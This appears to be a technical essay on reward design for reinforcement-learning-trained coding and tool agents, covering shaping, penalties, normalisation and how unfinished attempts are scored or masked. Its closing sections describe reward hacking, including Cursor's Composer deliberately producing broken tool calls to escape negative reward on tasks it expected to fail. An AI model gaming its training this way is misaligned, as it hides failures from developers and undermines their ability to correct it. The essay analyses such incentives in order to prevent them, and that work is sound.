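When $\gamma = 1$, the theorem requires the final potential $\Phi(s_T)$ to be zero. All attempts in a group start from the same prompt and files, so $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for all of them. Every attempt's total reward therefore changes by the same amount, and subtracting the group mean removes this change.

Suppose the potential in the date-parser task starts at 0, rises to 0.2 once the agent has reproduced the bug, and rises to 0.5 once it has edited the right function. An attempt that does both and then fails receives +0.2, +0.3 and, at the end, −0.5, for a total of 0. An attempt that does neither also totals 0. If the developer leaves out the final −0.5, the better attempt keeps its 0.5 and the group has a difference to learn from, but the reward is then a bonus for partial progress and the guarantee no longer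 applies. Li and Shi remark that the theory can be used to identify which added rewards are safe but offers little guidance on which are useful. When GRPO sees only the total, the rewards covered by the guarantee don't help because they add the same amount to every attempt in the group.

Potentials can still help if the algorithm credits each turn separately. Suppose $\Phi(s)$ is the chance of eventually succeeding from state $s$. A turn that raises this chance from 0.3 to 0.5 earns +0.2, even if a later mistake makes the attempt fail. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the true advantage of an action as its immediate reward plus $\gamma v(s') - v(s)$, where $v$ is the expected future reward from a state. The difference $\gamma v(s') - v(s)$ has the same form as $F$, with $v$ as the potential. GRPO estimates $v$ only for the start of the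 task. If a developer rewards individual turns and gives GRPO the total, later turns get credit for points the agent had already earned, and the error grows along the trajectory.

*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates the potentials from the group of attempts. When several attempts reach the same observation, such as a closed cabinet in a household simulation, their average later reward becomes the potential of that state. The method then compares the changes in potential after each action taken there. Opening the cabinet can get credit in a failed attempt if other attempts succeeded from the resulting state. Zheng and colleagues normalise these changes and use them as a separate advantage, so they do not claim Ng's guarantee.

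The method weights the extra signal most heavily when no attempt succeeds. But if rewards can only be 0 or 1, every potential in an all-fail group is zero, so there is no extra signal to weight. The method also depends on attempts returning to identical observations, which is much more likely in a small simulated house than in a code repository where each attempt has edited different lines.

### Penalties meant to change the best policy

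A penalty for a forbidden action is not offset by a later reward, and it should not be. Suppose a forbidden shortcut raises the chance of success from 60 to 70 per cent. With an outcome-only reward, the best policy takes the shortcut, and it would still do so under any added reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. With a penalty of $\lambda$, taking the shortcut earns $0.70 - \lambda$ on average, compared with 0.60 for obeying the rule, so the penalty works only if $\lambda$ is more than 0.10. Li and Shi argue for penalties because breaking a rule often makes an agent look more successful.

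It is easier to set a penalty for faults that don't affect the result, such as a mistyped path, because any penalty favours the policy with fewer faults when two policies are equally successful. Penalties are riskier for actions that often fail but sometimes help. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and running an unfamiliar command raises the chance of success from 60 to 65 per cent but the command fails half the time. A penalty of 0.1 per failure then cancels the benefit, and with any larger penalty the best policy no longer runs the command.

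These break-even values refer to average reward over many attempts. Within one group, a penalised success can still get a large positive advantage. If two of eight attempts succeed and one of those successes carries a 0.1 penalty, its advantage is +1.61, compared with +1.85 for the clean success. The update therefore reinforces the offence along with the rest of that trajectory, though less strongly than it reinforces the clean one. The penalised success would get a negative advantage only if the penalty exceeded 6/7. Dividing by the standard deviation distorts the break-even values further, since it enlarges the penalty in groups where every attempt has the same outcome.

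Yang and colleagues warn that each component a developer adds to the reward gives the policy something new to exploit. Potential-based shaping prevents one such exploit, in which the agent loops endlessly to collect reward. A penalty that isn't offset by a later reward has no comparable guarantee, so the developer has to check what the agent would gain by avoiding the penalty in unintended ways.

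### Normalising each reward separately

When a reward has several parts, developers usually add them up and normalise the total. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of agents for caregivers, notes that the parts with the highest variance then dominate the advantage. In the group with two successes and one penalised failure, the outcome has a variance of 0.19, while the 0.1 penalty has a variance of 0.001.

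Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that adding first also discards information. Take two attempts scored on two pass-or-fail criteria. Whether the better attempt satisfies one criterion or both, GRPO gives it +0.71 and the other −0.71, as long as the other satisfies neither. Their method instead normalises each reward within the group and only then adds them:

$$A_i = w_1\frac{r_{1,i} - \bar{r}_1}{s_1} + w_2\frac{r_{2,i} - \bar{r}_2}{s_2} + \dots$$

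The developer chooses each weight $w$. The attempt that satisfies both criteria now gets +1.41. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

Separate normalisation protects a small penalty from the outcome's larger variance, but it also erases the penalty's original size in every group, including those with mixed outcomes. In a group of eight with one offender, the penalty channel is always −2.65 for the offender and +0.38 for the rest. Suppose two attempts succeed, one of them is the offender, and both weights are 1. Before the final rescaling, the advantages are:

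| Attempt | Outcome | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | +1.73 | +0.38 | +2.11 |
| Success with the offence | +1.73 | −2.65 | −0.91 |
| Clean failure | −0.58 | +0.38 | −0.20 |

The algorithm now discourages a correct solution with one offence more than it discourages a failure with none. That may be right if the agent deleted a customer's database, but hardly if it mistyped a path. The coefficient no longer reflects the severity of the offence, so the weight has to. At a weight of 0.1, the correct solution with one offence gets an advantage of +1.47, but above about 0.65 its advantage is negative.

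Liu and colleagues tested separate normalisation on tool calling, with one reward between −3 and 3 for correct calls and another of 0 or 1 for correct format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO reached 30.2 per cent accuracy and 76.3 per cent correct format, while separate normalisation reached 32.8 and 80.7 per cent. When they kept the summed reward and only dropped the division by the standard deviation, accuracy was 29.3 per cent but the model never produced the correct format. This may be because the reward for correct calls had a range six times as wide as the format reward. Poolside also trains without the division, so omitting it does not always fail, but small rewards can then have little effect beside large ones. The results provide little evidence about long tasks, as accuracy on the benchmark's multi-turn section was only 2.0 per cent with GRPO and 2.5 per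 cent with separate normalisation.

Li and Shi also normalise the outcome and process scores separately and apply each penalty only to the tokens of the offending action. The model can then receive credit for the repair in a successful attempt while learning to avoid the bad call. In one of their experiments, combining the process rewards into a single total doubled the number of attempts the agent needed to learn the task.

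Changing a reward's weight does not always change how much a model prioritises it. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how many answers ran over, because staying short was much easier to learn than being right. Gating, which meant giving the length reward only for correct answers, worked better. With the rewards normalised separately, it raised accuracy on the AIME competition problems from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. The model had scored 55.4 per cent before training, so training with the ungated reward had made it worse at these problems.

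When a reward is gated on success, no attempt in an all-fail group qualifies for it, so the group's reward variance is zero and the group again produces no update. The model can no longer learn from such a group that short failures are better than long ones. If the developer gates the penalty for malformed calls in the same way, the model also cannot learn from those failures to make fewer malformed calls.

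## Scoring a trajectory that does not finish

When an attempt runs out of turns or tokens, the agent usually hasn't submitted anything for the verifier to judge, so the developer has to decide what reward to give it. The simplest choice is 0, the same as for a wrong submission. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 0 to coding agents that use up their budget, and Poolside does the same for timeouts.

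A fixed negative reward makes leaving a task unfinished worse than a wrong submission that scores 0. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training agents to act safely, gives −0.5 to any attempt that does not reach its stop condition, because a grader cannot reliably apply the scoring rubric to an incomplete transcript. *RETROAGENT* (Zhu, Gan and colleagues, 2026), which trains an agent to plan chemical syntheses, gives −1.0 to nearly every failure, including running out of budget.

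The penalty can also grow as the attempt nears the limit. DAPO introduced this for single long answers in 2025, and *WebSeer* (2025) applies the same idea to a search agent. For an output of $\ell$ tokens, with a safe length of $S$ and a hard limit of $H$, the added reward is

$$-\min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\ell - S}{H - S}\right)\right)$$

The penalty is zero up to the safe length, then rises steadily to 1 at the limit. If the safe length were 24,000 tokens and the limit 32,000, an output of 28,000 tokens would lose 0.5. Two outputs that differ by a few tokens get nearly the same reward, whereas a fixed penalty would give them very different rewards if the limit fell between them. But the answer scores at most 1 before the penalty, so an output that reaches the limit gets a total reward of at most 0.

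Some developers also reward finishing. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) allows a tool-using agent five turns. The agent gets +0.2 for calling a tool named Finish and −0.5 for reaching the limit without calling it.

The remaining option is to score the unfinished work. Early in the training of *SWE-Master* (2026), a coding agent, about 20 per cent of attempts ran out of turns or tokens, sometimes because the agent kept writing and revising tests without submitting. Hidden tests showed that 24.3 per cent of these unfinished attempts had already fixed the bug. Scoring them all 0 would therefore have marked about 5 per cent of all attempts as failures even though their fixes worked. The harness now submits the current patch when the agent reaches the limit and gives a reward of 0.5 if the patch passes.

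*CrossEnv* (2026), which trains agents on tasks that span several environments, gives credit for each additional check the agent's work passes, up to 0.85. The agent gets a further 0.10 to 0.15 only if it passes every execution check and gives a valid final answer.

| System | Unfinished attempt | Wrong submission |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic-SWE | 0 | 0 |
| *SWE-Master* | 0.5 if the patch passes, otherwise 0 | 0 |
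| *CrossEnv* | Credit for checks passed, up to 0.85 | The same credit, without the bonus |
| *Knowledge is Not Enough* | −0.5 | +0.2 for finishing, plus 0.5 if partly solved |
| *RUBAS* | −0.5 | Rubric score |
| *WebSeer* | Up to −1 added near the limit | Answer score, less any length charge |
| *RETROAGENT* | −1.0 | Not applicable, as the environment detects success |

These numbers are on different scales, so −1.0 in one system may be milder than −0.5 in another. How severe a penalty is depends on how the score for an unfinished trajectory compares with the same system's scores for success and for other kinds of failure.

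### Qwen3-Coder-Next's charge at the turn limit

The Qwen team trained its coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next with a penalty for unfinished attempts. The training system lowers the reward when an attempt exceeds a preset number of turns, which Qwen says is meant to discourage excessively long attempts and failure to terminate. To address termination before reinforcement learning began, the team had also removed example trajectories without a proper ending from the agent data.

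The main text of the technical report does not state the size of the penalty or the turn limit used in training. The 300-turn cap it mentions applies to benchmark evaluations. The main text also describes no comparison run without the penalty, so the report provides no evidence on whether the penalty worked.

The average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130 while this penalty was in use. That is not very surprising, because the penalty applies only at the limit. If the limit were 200, a correct repair would earn the same reward after 199 turns as after 20. The penalty discourages an earlier turn only if that turn makes an overrun more likely. Suppose one more test run raises the chance of success by one percentage point and the chance of overrunning by a tenth of a point. With a penalty of 0.5, the test run adds 0.01 to the expected reward and subtracts 0.0005, so the agent should run it.

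The growth is hard to interpret without knowing the turn limit. If the limit was 150 turns, an average of 130 would mean that many attempts ended close to it, and the penalty may have kept attempts shorter. If the limit was 300, most attempts probably ended well before reaching it.

A developer who wants to discourage both forced termination and long attempts can penalize them separately. *VideoGym* (2026), a training environment for agents that search long videos, computes an efficiency penalty between 0 and 1. Forced termination adds 0.4 and the number of turns adds up to 0.2, so an agent that finishes in time still gets a smaller penalty for using fewer turns.

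### Arctic-SWE's case for zero

In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues published the opposite choice for budget exhaustion. Their agent repairs Python code within 100 turns and 131,072 tokens, and they trained it under two sets of rules. The first gave 0 to every kind of failure. The second, used for their main runs, separated attempts that ran out from attempts that broke down:

| How the attempt ended | First rules | Main runs |
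|---|---|---|
| Submitted, tests pass | 1 | 1 |
| Submitted, tests fail | 0 | 0 |
| Turn, token, context or time budget exhausted | 0 | 0 |
| Malformed tool call or empty reasoning | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong submission command | 0 | −1 |
| Single response cut off midway | 0 | −1 |

Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that an agent that works for 100 turns without fixing a bug has made a genuine attempt. Its score of 0 already reflects the failure, and a further penalty would discourage exploration. A malformed call on the third turn gives no evidence of whether the model could have fixed the bug, so they score it below a genuine attempt.

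The −1 for a cut-off response also prevents a problem that a length penalty can cause. If longer attempts lose more reward, an attempt that breaks down after two turns loses almost nothing and can outscore an unsuccessful attempt of 100 turns. The main runs have no length penalty, and Liu, Wang and colleagues call the −1 rule nearly inert there. The rule can still change the update when a group contains seven ordinary failures and one malformed call. These now get different rewards, so the group produces advantages of +0.125 for each ordinary failure and −0.875 for the malformed call, whereas the first rules would have dropped the group.

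Their 4-billion-parameter model improved from 47.4 to 62.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified under the first rules, and a separate run under the second reached 65.0 per cent. The second run also used better training tasks, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of the scoring rules. Their controlled comparisons vary length penalties, normalisation and optimiser settings, but none adds a penalty for exhausting the budget. The runs show that an agent can learn well without such a penalty, but they don't test whether adding one would do harm.

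One of their baseline runs suggests that an agent that starts failing to submit its work can also recover without an explicit penalty. They trained the same model with a public recipe from the SkyRL project that bases the reward only on the final tests. At one update, the share of attempts that ended in a submission fell from 96 to 61 per cent and the average reward fell to 36.2 per cent, but the reward recovered within two updates. As long as some attempts in a group submit correct work, an outcome-only reward already favours those attempts over ones that never submit.

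Under Arctic-SWE's rules, an agent that fixes the bug but never submits gets 0 in training, but the evaluation harness runs the tests whether or not the agent submitted. If the agent's unfinished attempts resemble those in SWE-Master, training discourages some repairs that the evaluation would accept.

### What two small comparisons found

Direct tests of these choices are rare. *Visual Parallel Search* (2026), which trains a model to search large images, compared two runs of 40 updates. The first run gave unfinished attempts no reward for a correct answer, and the second kept the existing reward. At evaluation, the model from the first run left 14 attempts unfinished and the model from the second left 22, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.134).

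The test was also weaker than the number of unfinished attempts suggests. The first run marked 105 of its 2,560 training attempts as unfinished, but most of these had already scored 0. Setting all 105 to 0 lowered the average correctness score from 72.34 to 72.23 per cent, as much as removing about three full successes would.

*Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026) tested a much harsher scheme on a model that controls robots, giving −100 for an attempt cut off at the limit and −10 for a tool error. The model learned faster early in training under a milder scheme. The best overall score, 0.600 compared with 0.515 before reinforcement learning, came from combining the milder scheme with a rule that ended attempts only for format errors. Because the two schemes differed in both penalties, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the penalty for reaching the limit.

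One reason a very large penalty might slow learning is that group comparison then leaves little difference between correct and wrong submissions. The date-parser group has two successes, three wrong submissions and three unfinished attempts. If each unfinished attempt scores −100, then after division by the standard deviation the successes get +0.79, the wrong submissions +0.77 and the unfinished attempts −1.29. The update pushes almost as hard toward a wrong repair as toward a correct one.

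### Deciding when to submit

Even a modest penalty for running out of turns can change when an agent should submit. Suppose an agent has some turns left and a patch that would pass with probability 0.10 if submitted now. If it continues, it succeeds with probability 0.15, submits a wrong patch with probability 0.25, and runs out of turns with probability 0.60.

With no penalty, continuing is worth 0.15 and submitting 0.10, so the agent should continue. If an unfinished attempt costs $\lambda$, continuing is worth $0.15 - 0.60\lambda$, and the two options are equal when

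$$\lambda = \frac{0.15 - 0.10}{0.60} \approx 0.083$$

Above that value the agent should submit. Over 100 such decisions, the results are:

| | Submit now | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| Correct submissions | 10 | 15 |
| Wrong submissions | 90 | 25 |
| Unfinished attempts | 0 | 60 |

The penalty removes all 60 unfinished attempts, but the agent loses five successes and makes 65 more wrong submissions. A developer who tracks only the share of attempts that finish would see it rise from 40 to 100 per cent. Whether the penalty is worthwhile depends on effects the reward does not measure. Unfinished attempts use their whole budget, but wrong patches take up a reviewer's time, and someone may merge one.

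The change can also discourage exploration and so limit what the agent learns later. An agent that submits early no longer produces the long attempts from which it might have learned to turn a doubtful patch into a working one.

A bonus $b$ for every submission has the same effect as a penalty for not finishing. Submitting now is then worth $0.10 + b$ and continuing is worth $0.15 + 0.40b$, so the break-even value of $b$ is again about 0.083. If only correct submissions earn the bonus, it multiplies the value of both options by the same factor, and the agent should still continue. CrossEnv's completion bonus works this way, so a worthless final answer does not earn it.

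SWE-Master's half credit reverses the decision. If 24.3 per cent of the unfinished attempts contain a working patch, the expected reward for continuing is $0.15 + 0.60 \times 0.243 \times 0.5$, or about 0.22. The 0.5 multiplier is a penalty compared with full credit, but it still gives the agent more reward for continuing to the limit than a score of 0 would.

The threshold of 0.083 assumes that training follows average reward. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can remove the threshold almost entirely. In a group of eight where the other seven attempts all continue, continuing has an average advantage about 0.11 higher than submitting when there is no penalty. With any positive penalty, however small, submitting has the higher average advantage, by about 0.29. The reversal comes from groups without a success, where the division scales the difference between a wrong submission and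 an unfinished attempt to the same size however small the penalty is. The only lower limit on the penalty that causes this reversal comes from the small constant that many implementations add to keep the divisor above zero. Without the division, the threshold stays at 0.083.

These calculations also assume that the agent can tell how close it is to the limit. If the transcript does not show the remaining budget, the agent can only learn to submit earlier in general, even on tasks where it has plenty of turns left.

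### Ranking one failure above another

When an agent has almost no chance of success, its best policy depends on which kind of failure scores highest. Under the scheme of Tang, Wang and Zhang, published in January 2026, the agent also gets +0.1 for each tool call that works. An agent that cannot solve the task earns 0.2 by finishing at once, 0.6 by making four working calls and then finishing, and at most 0 by making five working calls without a Finish. The scheme clearly favors finishing, but it also rewards calls that contribute nothing.

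The difference between +0.2 and −0.5 is 0.7, more than eight times the break-even charge in the submission example. An agent facing that choice would have to submit, because when 60 per cent of continued attempts run out, the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is larger than the highest possible success rate of 0.40.

Sometimes an agent should finish without a solution. In one example from Tang, Wang and Zhang, a user asks for download links from a private Instagram account. A model trained only on tool documentation gets an error, calls three tools that do not exist, and then recommends third-party websites. A model that also received skills learned through reinforcement learning tries both links, sees the same error and reports that the account is private. With the finishing bonus, a report like this scores higher than running to the limit. But a made-up answer gets the same bonus,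 so the separate score for solving the task has to distinguish them.

RETROAGENT's ranking avoids this problem. The agent must break a target molecule down into chemicals that a laboratory can buy, and the environment automatically detects a complete route, so the agent cannot escape the −1.0 by submitting an incomplete one. It gets −1.5 only if it never makes a valid tool call.

Zhu and colleagues subtract the group mean from each score and divide by the standard deviation, so scoring failures at −1.0 and full successes at +1.0 has the same effect as scoring them at 0 and 1. On the 0-to-1 scale, an attempt with no valid call scores −0.25. In a group without a success, the division enlarges the small gap between this score and that of the other failures, so a lone attempt with no valid call is strongly discouraged. Early in training, this teaches the model to call its tools correctly. Once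 every attempt contains at least one valid call, all failures score the same, and a group without a success again produces no update.

A penalty for poor conduct can also rank a completed attempt below an unfinished one. RUBAS subtracts 0.6 from a completed attempt whose final response contains no reasoning, to stop the model from skipping reasoning as a shortcut. If such an attempt scores 0 on the rubric, its total is −0.6, which is lower than the −0.5 for running out of tokens.

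*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents that work with text and images, penalises reasoning turns that use up their token allowance without producing a tool call or a correct answer. It also penalises unsuccessful attempts that stop after very few tool calls. In the submission example, suppose the penalty for running out is 0.2, so continuing has a value of 0.03. A penalty of more than about 0.078 for an early wrong submission would then make continuing the better choice again. The agent could avoid that penalty by making a few pointless calls before giving up.

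### Estimating what the limit cut off

Older reinforcement-learning methods often avoid choosing a score for an interrupted attempt. They train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the future reward from any state. When a time limit stops an attempt in state $s_T$, the algorithm adds the critic's estimate $v(s_T)$ to the rewards already collected:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^T v(s_T)$$

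This is called bootstrapping. For a coding agent whose only reward comes at the end, with $\gamma = 1$, the total is $v(s_T)$. An attempt interrupted just before it submits a promising patch might get 0.8, while one stuck in a loop might get 0.02. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) points out that treating a time limit as a true ending introduces bias.

In an experiment in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert supervised a policy and could trigger an emergency stop. When training treated each stop as the end of the attempt, the policy learned to put avoiding stops above everything else and its success rate collapsed, even though the reward added for an intervention was always zero. Ending the attempt removed all the reward the policy could have earned afterwards, and that loss acted as a penalty.

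Whether 0 is the right value for an unfinished attempt depends on why the limit exists. If users will impose the same limit, 0 is right because the attempt would have earned nothing. If the limit exists only to save compute during training and is higher in evaluation, as in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, a 0 undervalues attempts that would have succeeded with more time.

GRPO and other methods without a critic have no estimate of $v(s_T)$. The group's average reward estimates the chance of success from the start of the task, and no other attempt is likely to have reached the same half-edited repository. The trainer could copy the container and sample several continuations, but that would use the compute the limit was meant to save. If the trainer gave the interrupted attempt the average score of the others, its advantage would be zero and its tokens would not affect the update,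 much as if the trainer had masked them.

A separate predictor can partly make up for the missing outcome of an unfinished attempt. Gill and colleagues represent each action and tool result as a vector, then compare a partial attempt with past successes and failures on the same task. During GRPO training on τ²-bench's retail tasks, they stopped an attempt once the predictor's confidence was high enough and used the predicted outcome as the reward. They did this to save compute, but the same kind of prediction could score an attempt that had reached its limit.

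The results depended on how heavily training relied on the predictor. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 20.8 per cent of test tasks before training and 35.0 per cent after ordinary GRPO. The most cautious version of early stopping reached 35.6 per cent with 10.1 per cent less computing, and the most aggressive reached 28.3 per cent with 63.0 per cent less. Each figure averages three runs that varied by two to four points, so the 0.6-point gain is negligible, but the 6.7-point drop suggests that wrong predictions damaged training. The predictor also needs examples of both success and failure on each task. On a set of simulated medical cases, its predictions for partial attempts were close to chance.

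*Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) estimates the missing value for search agents from how much progress each turn made toward an answer, but only when the trainer cuts an attempt short to save compute. An attempt that reaches the task's own interaction limit keeps the reward the environment returns.

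## Leaving unfinished or invalid trajectories out of training

A developer who can't find a fair score for an unfinished attempt can mask all of its tokens, so that the model learns nothing from it. DAPO introduced this for long single answers under the name overlong filtering. The usual reason, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that a low score would penalise correct text written before the cut-off. Agent developers also use masking. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, masks whole trajectories that run too long or exceed the limit on rounds, because these trajectories destabilised training.

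Suppose an attempt at the date-parser task finds the right file, corrects the leap-year condition and reaches the turn limit while running a final test. If other attempts in the group succeed, scoring this one 0 lowers the probability of both the correct repair and the slow finish.

### The case for masking

In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to repair scientific simulation code. They argue that hitting a limit does not show whether the earlier work was useful. If such attempts score 0, the model can also avoid the low score by writing less instead of solving the task. The attempts that hit a limit are often those at the hardest repairs.

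Their 4-billion-parameter model had 50 turns and 65,536 tokens per attempt. They compared a run that scored unfinished attempts 0 with one that also masked them:

| | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.339, up to 0.573, then down to 0.078 | 0.487 to 0.914 |
| Tokens per turn | 1,125 to 327 | 1,095 to 1,165 |
| Turns per attempt | 34.9 to 49.5 | 32.2 to 24.1 |
| Attempts that ran out | 29% to 39% | 28.9% to 2.3% |

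Without masking, the model learned to write much shorter turns. It then needed more turns, so more attempts hit the turn limit and the update discouraged even more of its text. With masking, the turns stayed the same length and the agent finished sooner. On 14 held-out repair tasks for a plasma simulator, training with the mask raised the average reward from 0.357 to 0.857.

This comparison has only one run of each kind, and the two runs already differed at the first recorded step, before masking could have had much effect. The later collapse is far larger than that initial gap, but reinforcement learning can collapse for many reasons. Geng and colleagues found no sign of one possible cause, a growing mismatch between the copy of the model that generates attempts and the copy being trained.

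### Out of the loss or out of the group

Geng and colleagues mask an unfinished attempt's tokens but still count its reward in the group mean. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) do the same in *SynPlanResearch-R1* for a web-research agent that has eight turns to answer a question. Between 10 and 15 per cent of its attempts ran out of turns or tokens. Each such attempt counts as −0.2 in the group's statistics, while a wrong answer in the right format counts as 0 and a fully correct one as 1.2.

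The −0.2 penalty affects training even though the model is never trained on the attempts that receive it. In a group with no correct answers, the penalty pushes the model toward finishing, whereas removing the unfinished attempts would leave only wrong answers with equal rewards, which produce no update. In a group with two correct answers, three wrong ones and three unfinished attempts, a wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.40 under Zeng and colleagues' method and −0.82 if the trainer removes the unfinished attempts.

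Zeng and colleagues also tried training on the unfinished attempts as negative examples. Scores fell on all four question sets they reported, from 0.650 to 0.631 on questions that require combining several facts and from 0.474 to 0.432 on WebWalkerQA, a test of website navigation. The other two drops were 1.8 and 1.3 points, so this is mild evidence for masking unfinished attempts.

Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, worked out why it matters whether the unfinished attempts stay in the average. They studied PPO, an older method that uses a critic, but the algebra also applies to group means if the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation. Let $C$ be the event that an attempt finishes, and let $b$ be the baseline, the value the algorithm subtracts from each reward. If only finished attempts enter the loss, the average update for a task is

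$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\mid C\big] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid C] + \big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid C]-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log P(C)$$

The first term on the right raises the average reward among finished attempts. The second term makes finishing more likely if $b$ is below that average.

If the trainer removes unfinished attempts from the baseline too, $b$ equals the average reward of finished attempts and the second term disappears. The agent then has no direct incentive to finish. If the trainer keeps their zero rewards in the baseline, $b$ is lower and the second term remains. In a group with two successes, three wrong submissions and three unfinished attempts, keeping the zeros lowers the baseline from 0.40 to 0.25, so the incentive to finish has a weight of 0.15.

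If training leaves out unfinished attempts, the measured objective can improve while the agent gets no better. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and six submit wrong patches, for a success rate of 25 per cent. If four of those six run out of turns instead, the success rate among finished attempts rises to 50 per cent, although still only two attempts succeed.

Zhou and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they removed unfinished attempts from both the policy's loss and the critic's training, the average reward of finished attempts rose, but the share of attempts that hit the limit approached 100 per cent and the overall reward stayed low. With no filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. In the best of the three runs, they masked unfinished attempts in the policy's loss but still trained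 the critic on them, though the share that hit the limit still spiked near step 160.

### DeepSWE and SWE-Master

Two projects that trained 32-billion-parameter coding agents reached opposite conclusions about masking. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) masks any attempt that reaches the context or step limit or takes more than 20 minutes to generate. With this rule, called compact filtering, the model improved from 23 to 42 per cent on SWE-bench Verified in 200 steps of reinforcement learning. In a separate comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, masking prevented or delayed a collapse in the reward. The agent also wrote less per turn and took more turns as training went on.

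Together AI says masking avoids rewarding accidental successes. An agent may fix the bug in its first ten steps without realising it, then edit random files until it hits the limit. If the tests still pass, the reward reinforces the random edits too. With masking, an agent earns reward only when it chooses to submit, which gives it a reason to test its work until it is confident.

When the developers of *SWE-Master* applied the same strategy, giving unfinished attempts a reward of 0 and masking them, the reward fell continuously and training eventually collapsed. Their own rule, which gives half credit for a working patch at the limit, sets the reward from the verifier's verdict $V$:

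$$R = \begin{cases} V & \text{if the agent submits} \\ 0.5\,V & \text{if it runs out of turns, tokens or time} \\ 0 & \text{if the container fails} \end{cases}$$

They mask attempts only for container failures and server errors. Under this rule the reward rose steadily and the attempts grew longer.

| | DeepSWE | SWE-Master |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation before reinforcement learning | No fine-tuning on example trajectories | Fine-tuning on about 60,000 examples |
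| Training tasks | 4,500 from R2E-Gym | A harder mix from several datasets |
| Attempts per task | 8 | 4 |
| Result of masking | Prevented or delayed collapse | Falling reward, then collapse |

SWE-Master attributes the disagreement to differences in the starting model and the data. DeepSWE started from a model without fine-tuning and trained on simpler tasks, whereas SWE-Master's model had already learned from long example trajectories. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it by masking attempts from a model without fine-tuning or by training on R2E-Gym alone. The training algorithm is a less likely cause, since both projects compare each attempt with the average of the others in its group and neither divides by the standard deviation.

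The two projects also compared masking with different alternatives. Together AI's explanation implies that, without masking, an unsubmitted patch could earn the full reward. SWE-Master compared masking with half credit. It also reports that giving unfinished attempts 0 without masking them led to collapse. About a quarter of these attempts contained working patches, and the collapse suggests that a large part of the problem was that neither masking nor a reward of 0 gave credit for those patches.

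The projects therefore differ most clearly in whether they reward a patch that the agent never submitted. Half credit may avoid some of the harm that Together AI describes, because submitting the same patch in time earns twice the reward. SWE-Master's harness also shows the agent how many turns remain, which makes it easier to submit in time. Neither project compared full credit, half credit and masking on the same model and tasks, so it isn't clear which would have worked best in either setting.

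### When masking removes too much

Masking can also leave too little to learn from. *What Broke & Why* describes a run in which a large share of useful attempts routinely hit the length limit. Masking them discarded most of the batch and left too few attempts in each group for their rewards to differ. The reward stopped improving, and the loss did not show why. Raising the limit so that long attempts could finish solved the problem.

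The choice between masking and scoring unfinished attempts hardly matters when the limit is generous, because few attempts reach it. In Pu and colleagues' AppWorld run, an average of 0.18 per cent of attempts reached the 32,768-token limit.

*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of coding models, found that when the trainer masked every truncated answer, performance improved rapidly and then declined. Heavier masking also made answers grow faster toward the length limit. Training was more stable and ended with better performance when the trainer masked only truncated answers that were neither incorrect nor repetitive, so a model stuck in a loop could still receive a penalty.

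### An incentive to be left out

Because masking works like an advantage of zero, an attempt that is likely to score below its group's average is better off being masked.

Suppose the agent can tell late in an attempt that its patch is wrong. In a group with two successes and six failures, submitting the patch has an advantage of −0.58, so the update makes submitting less likely in that situation. If the agent instead keeps working until it runs out of turns, the attempt is masked and produces no update. Over many groups, the agent can learn to run out of turns whenever it expects to fail. Including the unfinished attempt's 0 in the group mean generally encourages finishing, but running out of turns still avoids the penalty for submitting a wrong patch.

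The problem gets worse if a single bad turn is enough to exclude a trajectory. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes SimpleTIR, a method that leaves out any trajectory containing a "void turn", which often results from malformed output. This stabilised training, but such a rule could also let an agent avoid the penalty for failure by producing malformed output when it is likely to fail.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found this behaviour in its coding model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company trains the model on real use. Cursor releases a version to users, turns their responses into rewards, updates the model and checks the new version for regressions. A full cycle takes about five hours.

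Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call from Composer's training. Composer then learned to produce a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because it would never receive a negative reward for doing so. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls in training as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues also report that Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions.

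The model can learn this behaviour without reasoning about how Cursor trains it. On a task it usually fails, valid calls tend to lead to negative updates and broken calls lead to none, so broken calls become more likely relative to valid ones. On a task it usually solves, valid calls lead to positive updates and remain the better choice. A model that can tell these tasks apart will learn to break its calls mainly on the hard ones. Cursor doesn't report how often this happened, but its account fits what these updates would reinforce.

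The size of the new penalty also matters. Suppose success earns 1, an ordinary failure −1 and a broken call −0.2. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of success averages −0.8 from a real attempt, so it still scores higher by making a broken call. To remove this incentive on every task, the penalty must make a broken call score no better than an ordinary failure.

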